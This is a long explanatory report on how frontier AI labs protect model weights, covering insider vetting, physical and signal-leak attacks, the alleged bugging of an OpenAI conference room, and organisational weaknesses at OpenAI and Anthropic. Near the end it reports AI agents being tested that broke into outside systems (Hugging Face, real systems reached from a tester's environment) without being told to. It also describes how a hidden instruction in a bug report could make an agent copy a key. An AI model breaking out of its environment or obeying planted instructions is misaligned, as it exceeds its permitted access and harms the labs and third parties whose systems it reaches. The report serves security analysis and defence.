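RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of removing data. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. That figure probably overstates how often staff could stop a theft, because it covers only thieves who were caught and because warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. It still suggests that colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that software doesn't detect.

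At SL3, RAND recommends that a lab's insider programme train employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and tell them that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights. It also suggests having employees sign a statement about the consequences of a breach, which seems to make people more careful. At SL4, the lab adds monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, so that an insider cannot learn how to avoid all of them.

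Some of these measures have little evidence behind them. A lab can place a fake copy of the weights on a server and raise an alarm if anybody opens it, but many of RAND's experts thought such traps ineffective. RAND also includes occasional integrity tests for employees at SL4, but says it is unclear how well the tests predict who will steal, although some types do deter misconduct.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Axios that insider theft is hard to catch unless a company films its employees constantly or checks them whenever they leave. Few researchers would want to work like that, and the suspicion might discourage them from reporting their own mistakes.

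### What vetting can find

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and previous jobs. The investigation for a US government security clearance is much broader. According to *AI Security Priorities*, it covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, employment and social media. Investigators also take fingerprints and may use a polygraph, and lying to them can be a crime.

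*AI Security Priorities* proposes adapting this system for people in sensitive jobs at private labs. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers. It could also run selected checks without granting a clearance, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services. The experts who ranked the paper's priorities put this proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include it in their top ten for importance. Congress would probably have to decide which companies the system covers and how the government enforces it.

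Deeper checks could reveal debts, hidden foreign ties or an invented career. They are much less useful against someone who becomes a risk after joining. Ding's thefts began after a job offer, which no earlier investigation could have found. RAND therefore asks for extensive screening every six months of everyone with access to the weights. Even that has limits, since Hanssen and Montes both spied while working for organisations that vet their staff far more thoroughly than a company normally can. Delaney and colleagues conclude that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

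Checks also produce false alarms. A lab might have 3,000 employees, three of whom work for a thief. A check that catches 70% of such insiders but wrongly flags 3% of honest employees would flag about two of the three, along with about 90 honest people. The lab could not dismiss all of them, and investigating each one would be slow and unpleasant. If it checked only the 50 people who can read the weights freely, it would wrongly flag one or two. So a lab that has already limited how many people have access can vet them more thoroughly, at lower cost and with less harm to innocent employees.

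Questions about foreign contacts would mainly harm people who were born abroad or have family there. Labs have a reason to ask, since RAND cites reports that China threatens exiles and other individuals around the world. But an employee whose parents are under threat is a victim, and he is less likely to ask the lab for help if it already treats him as a suspect. Questions about mental health may similarly discourage people from seeking treatment.

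Formal clearances would have a larger effect on foreign researchers, because the US generally grants them only to citizens. A lab that required one to work on the weights would exclude most of its foreign staff, however trustworthy they were. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people. A lab could avoid the citizenship rule by running selected checks without requiring a clearance, but some researchers would still prefer an employer that asked fewer questions.

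### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", according to the company's February 2026 risk report, because defending against them would require more investment in security than it had made. Delaney and colleagues, who quote the report, give the example of employees who work with a state's intelligence service.

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The two differ less on insiders than they first appear to. SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee, but a state that recruits or plants one is in a higher class of attacker. Anthropic's exclusion covers the insiders with the most outside help, and doesn't establish how well ASL-3 could stop an employee acting alone.

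Delaney and colleagues want labs to give regulators approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. A regulator could then at least see whether 20 people or 2,000 are able to copy a model. Delaney and colleagues would keep these reports confidential, because a description of the defences could help a malicious employee. They also ask how many people each lab has flagged as possible risks, as far as employment and privacy law allows.

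## When do buildings and equipment matter?

The cleaner who works around an engineer's desk at night and the electrician who services the data centre have no login, so they won't be on a list of everyone who can read the weights. But both can get close enough to a machine to attach a device to it. According to RAND, somebody who can touch a system can in most cases also get meaningful access to the information on it.

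Disk encryption isn't enough to stop an intruder who can reach the computer, because they can attach a small device to the keyboard that records the password when an authorised user next types it.

### Seven physical attacks and two related ones

RAND lists seven ways to gain physical access. Two other attacks, eavesdropping and reading leaked signals, require getting near the building or its cables. The examples below are RAND's, and the last column follows its descriptions where they name a type of attacker and is inferred where they don't.

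| Attack | Example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Walking up to a sensitive machine | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank | Anyone who can pass for staff, or hire someone who does |
| Leaving infected devices for staff to find | A USB device from a car park on a base in the Middle East infected the US Defense Department in 2008 | Almost anyone |
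| Getting at devices in homes, hotels or airports | Someone reportedly copied a US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China in 2007 | Burglars, and states with more reach |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | Activists gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras | Skilled hackers |
| Breaking into protected hardware | An attacker freezes memory chips with liquid nitrogen and reads the keys left in them | Probably only large organisations |
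| Armed break-in | Robbers overcame a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers | Criminals who want equipment, trained teams who want data |
| Military takeover | Soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup | States and exceptionally large criminal groups |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | The Soviet Union used laser microphones at up to 1,600 feet (about 490 metres) as early as 1947 | Anyone for a simple bug, mostly states for major cables |
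| Reading leaked signals | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine from an office below the embassy | Specialists |

The tools for the simplest attacks are cheap. An attacker can buy a USB drive that types commands as if it were a keyboard for $80, or an ordinary-looking USB cable with a hidden chip that lets him control the computer remotely for $180. By comparison, the cheapest zero-day in RAND's price range costs about $10,000. The main difficulty is getting the cable to the right desk, though few people are careful about which cable they use.

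Breaking into protected hardware takes much more skill. Some devices store encryption keys in tamper-resistant chips. Attackers have drilled into such chips, dissolved their covers with acid and disturbed them with lasers or irregular clock signals. As with side channels, this would give a thief the key but not the weights.

An armed team or an army can get past almost any lock, but everyone will know about the attack. A covert thief can run a stolen model for months before the lab suspects anything, while a government that seizes a data centre has to expect retaliation. Seizure is therefore a plausible way to get weights mainly in a war or a coup, or where the government already controls the territory.

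### Listening and leaked signals

A wiretap can capture the weights if a lab sends them unencrypted between two sites. Encryption in transit, which RAND requires at SL2, largely removes that danger. A hidden microphone or camera is more useful for collecting passwords, names and plans.

Some side channels also work from a distance, without any software on the machine. Changing currents in a computer produce faint radio waves, and its parts hum and click as their workload changes. Security agencies call this kind of leak TEMPEST. RAND cites researchers who recovered decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Other researchers identified passwords from the sound of typing, picked up by a phone's microphone. An attacker who can infect an employee's phone could do this without visiting the lab.

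The main defences are metal shielding and distance. A shielded room has conductive walls, floor, ceiling and doors, with filters where power and data cables pass through, because cables can carry signals out of the room. In open air, a radio signal's power falls to about a quarter each time the distance doubles, so a receiver 64 metres away picks up about 1/256 as much power as one at 4 metres. A data centre with a fence far from the building therefore has an advantage over a server room that shares a wall with another company.

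An attacker can also create such signals on purpose. Malicious software already placed on a computer with no network connection can send data through the speakers as ultrasound, or make a disk cable or the memory act as a weak radio transmitter. A nearby device has to receive the signal, and a phone in someone's pocket may be enough. This is one reason to keep phones away from the machines that hold the weights.

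### Data centres, offices and everywhere else

Full copies of the weights are mostly kept in data centres. When a lab rents computing power, the cloud provider normally hires the guards, admits the repair staff and buys the servers. The provider may in turn lease the building from another company. The lab controls its own software and accounts, and it may hold the encryption keys. It can require visitor logs and inspections in the contract, but it does not decide who enters the building.

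RAND counts the use of cloud providers' data centres as a protection at SL1. This is true for a small company, because a large provider guards its buildings better than a start-up guards its own server room. A frontier lab has more to lose, and if it keeps copies of its weights at four rented sites, their security depends on four sets of guards and technicians. Confidential computing reduces how much the lab has to trust those staff, although a capable state may be able to break the chip's protections.

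Offices contain laptops and badges that can be stolen, and conversations there can be overheard. Offices may also contain weights. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops and other hardware sometimes still stored them, though she expected labs to end this. In a rented office, the lab controls its own floors, but the landlord may choose the cleaners and control the lobby, lifts and cable ducts. If the lab keeps all its weights in data centres, a burglar in the office can at most steal something that gives access to them, such as an engineer's logged-in computer.

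At home, the employee decides who comes in, including plumbers, guests and dates, any of whom might be working for an attacker. On a trip, hotel staff can enter the room and border officials can demand the laptop. RAND says states often access people's devices at airports under the guise of a security check. It also describes an attacker who copies an encrypted drive and uses a camera hidden in the hotel room to film the owner typing the password. Since the lab can't secure a hotel, it can send the employee abroad with a spare laptop that has no access to the weights.

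### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

During a security sweep on 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. In October the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and most of what is publicly known comes from prosecutors and OpenAI.

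The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and Wi-Fi. The manufacturer sells it for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device in company*. Prosecutors say that on about 28 September Alfozan plugged the device, hidden in toilet paper, into the television's USB port. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* reports that prosecutors also allege he encrypted its memory card and altered the device so that no data could pass between it and the television. The television would then have supplied only power, which a hidden recorder needs to run for days.

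The OpenAI conference room where a listening device was found had no camera, and only executives and their assistants could book it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan, the employee arrested in the case, near the room. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that an unattended bag in another room contained his identification and a second, similar device. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to trace where the first device came from.

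The sweep seems to have caught that device within two days. But prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings on Alfozan's computer of meetings and conversations at OpenAI throughout September (*Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, The Straits Times, 2026). If so, something else must have made the earlier recordings without OpenAI noticing.

Prosecutors have pointed to his contacts with people linked to the Saudi government, and his lawyers deny any covert ties. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, though at the same hearing a prosecutor said there was evidence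 of trade-secret material on his computer. The two sides still disagree about what he had and why. The trial is due to start on 20 January.

None of this is evidence that anyone reached the weights. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The company made this assessment itself while the FBI was still investigating, but the charge also concerns only speech. A microphone cannot copy a 2 TB file, but it could record conversations about who approves copies, when the lab plans to move a model to a new site, or which weakness the security team has not yet fixed, and a thief could use any of that.

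The case is better evidence about office security. If the allegations are true, an employee with a valid badge entered a room he had no work reason to be in and left a $14 device there. A lock on the room and a camera inside it would have made that harder. An outside cleaner could have done the same thing, and OpenAI would have had fewer records to identify him.

### What each level requires

RAND's physical requirements start with ordinary building security and, at the highest level, come close to the rules for top-secret government sites. The table lists the main additions at each level.

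| Level | Places that hold the weights | Offices, devices and staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A cloud provider's normal data centre security | Screens that lock when idle |
| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors | Secure offices, careful disposal of printed papers, strict rules for remote work |
| SL3 | Guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders, routine searches for unauthorised devices | Testers who try to get into the buildings |
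| SL4 | More guards and electronic systems, a log of all access, no personal devices near the weights, protection from eavesdropping and the simplest leaked-signal attacks | A ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | An isolated network outside production use, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, most communication disabled in hardware | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

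At SL3, RAND asks labs to search for hidden devices as part of protecting the weights. A lab could comply fully without ever looking behind the television in a conference room, because no weights are stored in that room.

The device rules and the isolated network depend on each other. Once a lab cuts the network connection, an attacker has to carry software in and data out on a physical object. RAND cites a study by ESET, a security company, which found 17 families of malicious software over 15 years that were built to attack isolated networks. All of them used USB devices, and ESET suspected state involvement in every case. Isolating a network therefore gives much less protection if technicians can plug in their own drives.

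Supervision is expensive because large data centres need constant repairs. If a site has 30 technicians on a shift and each needs an escort, the lab has to pay for 60 people. The escorts also have to understand the work well enough to notice when a technician connects the wrong cable.

### Why the building has to come first

A lab can hire guards and start a visitor log in a few weeks. Shielding is harder to add because builders have to cover whole rooms and reroute the cables that enter them. An isolated network needs its own cabling and equipment, and a way to bring in new software without opening a connection. RAND says that reaching SL5 would require rethinking how data centres are built and that some of this work may take years.

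Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and the lab then uses it for six. If the plans leave out shielding, the lab either goes without it for up to six years or shuts down rooms full of expensive chips to install it. A lab that rents has less control, because it may sign its contract after the provider has finished the design. It has to know which security level it wants, and persuade the provider to build for it, before it has a model that needs it.

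RAND generally advises labs to finish one security level before paying for the next, but says that labs that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest to put in place. The SL5 draft standard also starts with these measures.

The simplest arrangement would put the engineers and the weights on one guarded site, but Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. If they stay in the city, the lab needs a guarded room there with a protected link to the data centre, and that room needs the same supervision and device checks.

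### Is physical security a minor part of the risk?

Buildings and equipment probably matter less to criminals who work from a distance. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code without entering its offices. A remote attacker can try hundreds of companies in a month, while a burglar has to be in one place and risks arrest there. RAND cites more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public, of which almost 12% had some physical element. Those breaches cover all kinds of data, and the count may define "physical" differently, so the figure is only a rough guide to what criminals do and is weak evidence about theft of weights.

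The claim is much weaker when the attacker is a state. An intelligence agency can hire local criminals without telling them who it is, so a burglar's risk of arrest matters less to it. RAND says this leaves a capable attacker with nearly no risk if the building is easy to enter. The agency can also wait for an engineer to travel. If the lab rents a data centre in the state's own territory, officials may be able to enter with a legal order. RAND warns that its analysis understates the danger for labs in countries whose intelligence services are used to operating at home.

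A state can also get in through suppliers. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz. The operation shows how much effort a state will make to reach a target that has no internet connection. A frontier lab's data centre has suppliers too, and the supply chain checks that RAND recommends at SL3 cover even the air conditioners.

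Physical attacks also make up a larger share of the risk as a lab improves its other defences. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance per year of losing its weights to a remote attack and a 3% chance of losing them to somebody who gets into a building. Physical attacks are then about a tenth of the risk. If better software and procedures cut the remote chance to 3% while physical security stays the same, physical attacks become half of the risk.

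## How does a lab's organisation change its exposure?

A thief who steals a login, bribes an engineer or hides a recorder gets whatever the lab has made available through that account, person or room. The amount depends on how widely the lab shares information, who can overrule its security team, how fast it releases products and how much it relies on other companies. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because its employees have talked to reporters and outsiders have broken into its systems at least twice. Its competitors' failings are less well known but may be just as bad.

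### One repository for most of the code

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to five people who spoke to Reuters for a November 2026 report carried by The Indian Express. Anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

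Programmers like a single repository because they can fix a shared function once for every program that uses it, but one stolen login may then open everything. Suppose a lab has 20 projects with 100 engineers each, and each engineer's login has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. If every engineer can read all the code, a thief has an 86% chance each year of gaining access to a particular project's code. If only the project's own engineers can read it, the chance is about 10%. The real benefit of dividing the code is smaller, because a determined attacker would target those 100 engineers.

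The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material for an attacker or an employee. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Overly broad permissions do more harm when people have such tools, because they no longer need to know where to look.

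OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Even without the weights in it, OpenAI's monorepo could help a thief who got as far as Hacktron's researchers did in July 2026, because code often shows where a company stores its files and which programs may open them. Outsiders don't know how much of this the monorepo reveals.

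### The 2023 intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

Early in 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that the intruder got into an online forum for employees but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. OpenAI says the intruder saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. This limits the damage, but it also suggests that every employee could read details of the company's most important model.

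OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data, or the police, because they believed he had no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a hacker works for a state, and they did not report the case to the agencies best able to check. OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

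That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. Nobody has published evidence that China had done so.

OpenAI later dismissed him. He says this followed his warnings to the board. The company denies that his security concerns were the reason and disputes his description of its security. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns* gives leaking information as the reason.

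### Why labs share so much

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because openness fosters the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Many of the people they want to hire come from universities, where researchers discuss their work freely, and may prefer an employer that lets them keep doing so. Sharing also saves time, because a team that can read about a failed experiment doesn't need to repeat it.

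More readers also find errors sooner. If each reader of a design has a one-in-100 chance of spotting a flaw in it, ten readers will find it about 10% of the time and 200 readers 87% of the time. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, just as it does with the number of people who can copy the weights.

The alternative is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that employees see only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting research methods and make it stricter at each level from the second to the fifth. At the top two levels, a lab might need shielded, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to reshape how a company operates.

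Protecting the weights takes much less of this, because a lab can keep them on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its methods. This preserves most of the benefits of openness, because researchers can read each other's results and criticise each other's designs without being able to copy the finished model. The lab should also restrict a few other things, such as the keys, the names of those who approve copies and the list of flaws it hasn't fixed yet.

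Strict secrecy can also make it harder to raise a warning. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on confidential information, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which relays an Associated Press report. The researchers wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had undermined its culture of openly discussing risks. One said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with an outside organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety issues or speaking out. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now hesitate to discuss a weakness with anyone, and a lab depends on its staff to report suspicious behaviour.

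### Who can overrule the security team?

A manager with a release date feels the effects of a delay at once, whereas a theft may never happen, or the lab may never discover it. If the security team can only advise, the manager will often decide to go ahead. RAND therefore wants labs at SL4, its fourth security level, to let the team refuse compromises on security. But a team that gets the blame for breaches and not for lost sales may refuse too much.

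Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the five people told Reuters. They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 2026) describes a more specific case. Before the summer of 2026, two employees wrote to executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

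That dispute was mainly about controlling models under test, so it is indirect evidence about the security of the weights, but it does show who made the decision. According to employees, Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Stuckey joined in October 2024, so he had no part in the response to the earlier warnings.

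OpenAI disputes the general picture. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions show the security programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". Drew Pusateri, another spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI takes all reports seriously, has internal channels for them and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster".

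Reporters mostly hear from employees whose requests failed, and seldom hear about the security team's successful requests. But the Times saw the messages, and the complaints span several years, so they are less likely to come from one or two people with a grudge.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security team with more authority, which from early April directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. This is the company's own account, and no reporter has checked it with staff. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly as a "forcing function" to get departments with different bosses to work together. A public deadline may help where the security team has no authority over another department.

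### How speed adds to the exposure

Every new product brings new code, servers and accounts that somebody has to check. If 50 changes a week need a security review and a lab has enough reviewers for 40, more than 500 unreviewed changes pile up in a year. The lab can hire more reviewers, accept the backlog or ship less.

Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was adding infrastructure so quickly. Its pace caused a similar problem in training, though not one that gave thieves an opening. It was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

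Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) argues that in a race, spending on the next model always takes priority over spending on protection.

Labs sometimes accept delays to improve security. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

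Security projects can also delay one another. In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for a prototype of an extremely secure working environment from the middle of that month to the end of September, so that the same people could make ordinary security improvements first. By October it had built the prototype, mainly to learn how much such isolation would reduce productivity.

### What the reassigned engineers can and cannot show

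OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff to security in 2026. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, who is in charge of product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also rotated some researchers into security and safeguards, and in late November it announced that more than 100 further employees would move to safety and security projects.

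These numbers show that both companies gave up other work, but they can't be used to compare the two. OpenAI's figure is a quarter of a group whose size is not public. Anthropic's figure of 150 people equals about 7% of its staff at the end of 2025, but the company has been growing quickly and some of the 150 worked on reliability. Neither company has said how many of these people worked on protecting the weights, or how many had any security experience.

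The figures also don't cover what the engineers overlooked. Anthropic's effort started in April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. But in July the company discovered that its models had been breaking into real systems from an outside tester's environment, and it admitted that its hardening work had missed such tests. In the autumn, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, found another way in.

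Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed also doesn't show how many were serious, how many remain or how quickly new ones appear. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine companies' governance records and interview their staff, because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. They add that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a problem for labs that change this quickly.

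### Through a vendor into Anthropic's Slack

The Washington Post made Cathedral's intrusion public in late October 2026. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. For several days its researchers attacked Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack other companies' programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. According to Инк, the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

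Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said the exposed data included contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records, and that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and reconnected the affected services only after the vendors confirmed the flaws were fixed.

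Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data.

Both sides have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. A week after the story appeared, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would test its defences too, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

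Infobae compares a lab to two companies, one that guards the model closely and one that sells licences and pays salaries using ordinary business software. The intrusion fits this comparison, since Cathedral got into the business side but, by Anthropic's account, not the side that guards the model. The two sides share staff, however, so a spy could use salary data and private messages to learn which engineers work on the weights and which are unhappy, and then try to recruit one.

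Anthropic is working to replace outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the number of vendors that can let an intruder in, but Anthropic's engineers must find and fix all the flaws themselves. RAND warns small companies against home-made security tools for that reason. A lab with many engineers and capable AI models may do better, though probably not for every program it needs, such as those for payroll and calendars.

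### Testers, cloud hosts and other partners

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, a vendor it used to analyse website traffic, had copied the names and email addresses of some API customers. That data is of little direct use to someone who wants weights, though it helps in writing convincing phishing messages.

Outside testers get much closer to a model. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the Israeli start-up Irregular was the testing firm in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A weakness at one contractor can therefore affect several labs. In Anthropic's case, the testing environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. The earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of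 the US Congress. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The testers did not need the weights for their work. Anthropic's new rules let a testing environment connect only to the model's API by default, and require testers to check this before every evaluation. A partner who works this way adds accounts that somebody could misuse, but not another copy of the weights.

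A cloud host is different because its machines hold the weights. Intruders reached unfinished weights at Fireworks AI through a cloud host. A lab can reduce its dependence on hosts by building its own data centres, as Anthropic has begun to do. In October, Anthropic added two goals to its roadmap, one for the physical security of data centres and one for the security of the machines, because it will have to take over more of the work that a host used to do. Moving to its own data centres improves security only if Anthropic does that work better than a cloud company with many years of practice.

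### AI agents as users

Many of the accounts at a lab now belong to AI agents, which need passwords or keys to write code, run tests and start jobs on the computing cluster. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents has grown to a scale that traditional methods of controlling access "weren't built for". If 2,300 employees each ran four agents, the lab would have to control the access of 9,200 agents as well as its staff. Some agents would exist for only an hour, so a quarterly review of permissions would miss them.

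The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the engineer's login, with all the engineer's access. The logs then do not show whether the engineer or the agent opened a file. It is safer to give each agent its own account, with access only to what the task requires and a key that expires when the task ends. But someone has to work out what each task requires, and an engineer in a hurry will be tempted to allow access to everything.

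Outsiders can also influence an agent through the text it reads. An attacker might hide an instruction in a bug report to copy a key to a certain address. An engineer would ignore it, but an agent might obey. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without any outsider telling them to, so a lab also has to guard against agents that nobody has tampered with.

Anthropic says it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical development work, which AI will search for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". These records would give a thief a single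 description of how the lab works, so the lab would have to guard them almost as carefully as the weights.

### An old security department or a new one

A large technology company that builds AI usually has a security department that is older than its AI team and has years of experience vetting staff, running data centres and dealing with state hackers. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at leading labs in 2024. One of its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Gladstone heard of staff who took their laptops to a café to work. One lab's security official reportedly thought China had stolen nothing because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, but a thief could have kept a stolen model private.

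Gladstone withheld the labs' names to protect its sources, and its findings are more than two years old. A company's age and size do not guarantee good security. Linwei Ding stole AI secrets from Google, and a US government review criticised Microsoft's security culture after a 2023 breach. A large company also has more employees, more old systems and more products through which an attacker can enter.

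Rapid growth is a particular security problem for start-ups. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number some months earlier, so more than half its staff had been there for only a few months. Colleagues who have just met are less likely to notice when someone behaves oddly, and permissions granted when everyone knew each other may still be in force. In March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, it was only beginning to introduce several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

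Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security told the Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace over four years". But a young company can change course quickly. Anthropic stopped most product development and moved 150 engineers within a few months, which would be hard at a company with dozens of established products and a separate manager defending each one.

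## Do procedure and policy matter more than hardware and software?

An engineer reassigned to security at an AI lab could spend the next six months cutting permissions and following up on overdue patches, or building an interface that never releases the weights. The better choice depends on whether the lab loses more to procedural and administrative weaknesses, meaning bad rules and decisions, or to flaws in its technology.

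### The case for procedure and policy

The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model had legitimate copies, so they didn't have to break any software. Linwei Ding was a Google employee when he took the company's AI secrets. In all three cases, the most important factor was whom the company had trusted and with what.

Many technical flaws also stay open for reasons that have little to do with technology. Hacktron's researchers entered OpenAI's forum through a flaw that the software's developers had already fixed. Companies generally know how to install an update or narrow a permission, but they fail to do it because nobody is responsible or because a manager wanted the time for something else.

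Managers also decide whether a technical protection exists. A restricted interface does nothing until somebody pays for it, moves the researchers onto it and refuses most of their requests for exceptions. Within a week, a lab could also cut the number of people who can copy its weights, whereas new hardware may take years.

The claim that procedure and policy matter more than hardware and software is useful only if it means that a lab could have prevented a theft with the technology it already had. People write all software, so one could blame any flaw on whoever hired the programmer or set the deadline. The claim would then be true by definition and wouldn't help a lab decide what to fix.

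### The case for technology

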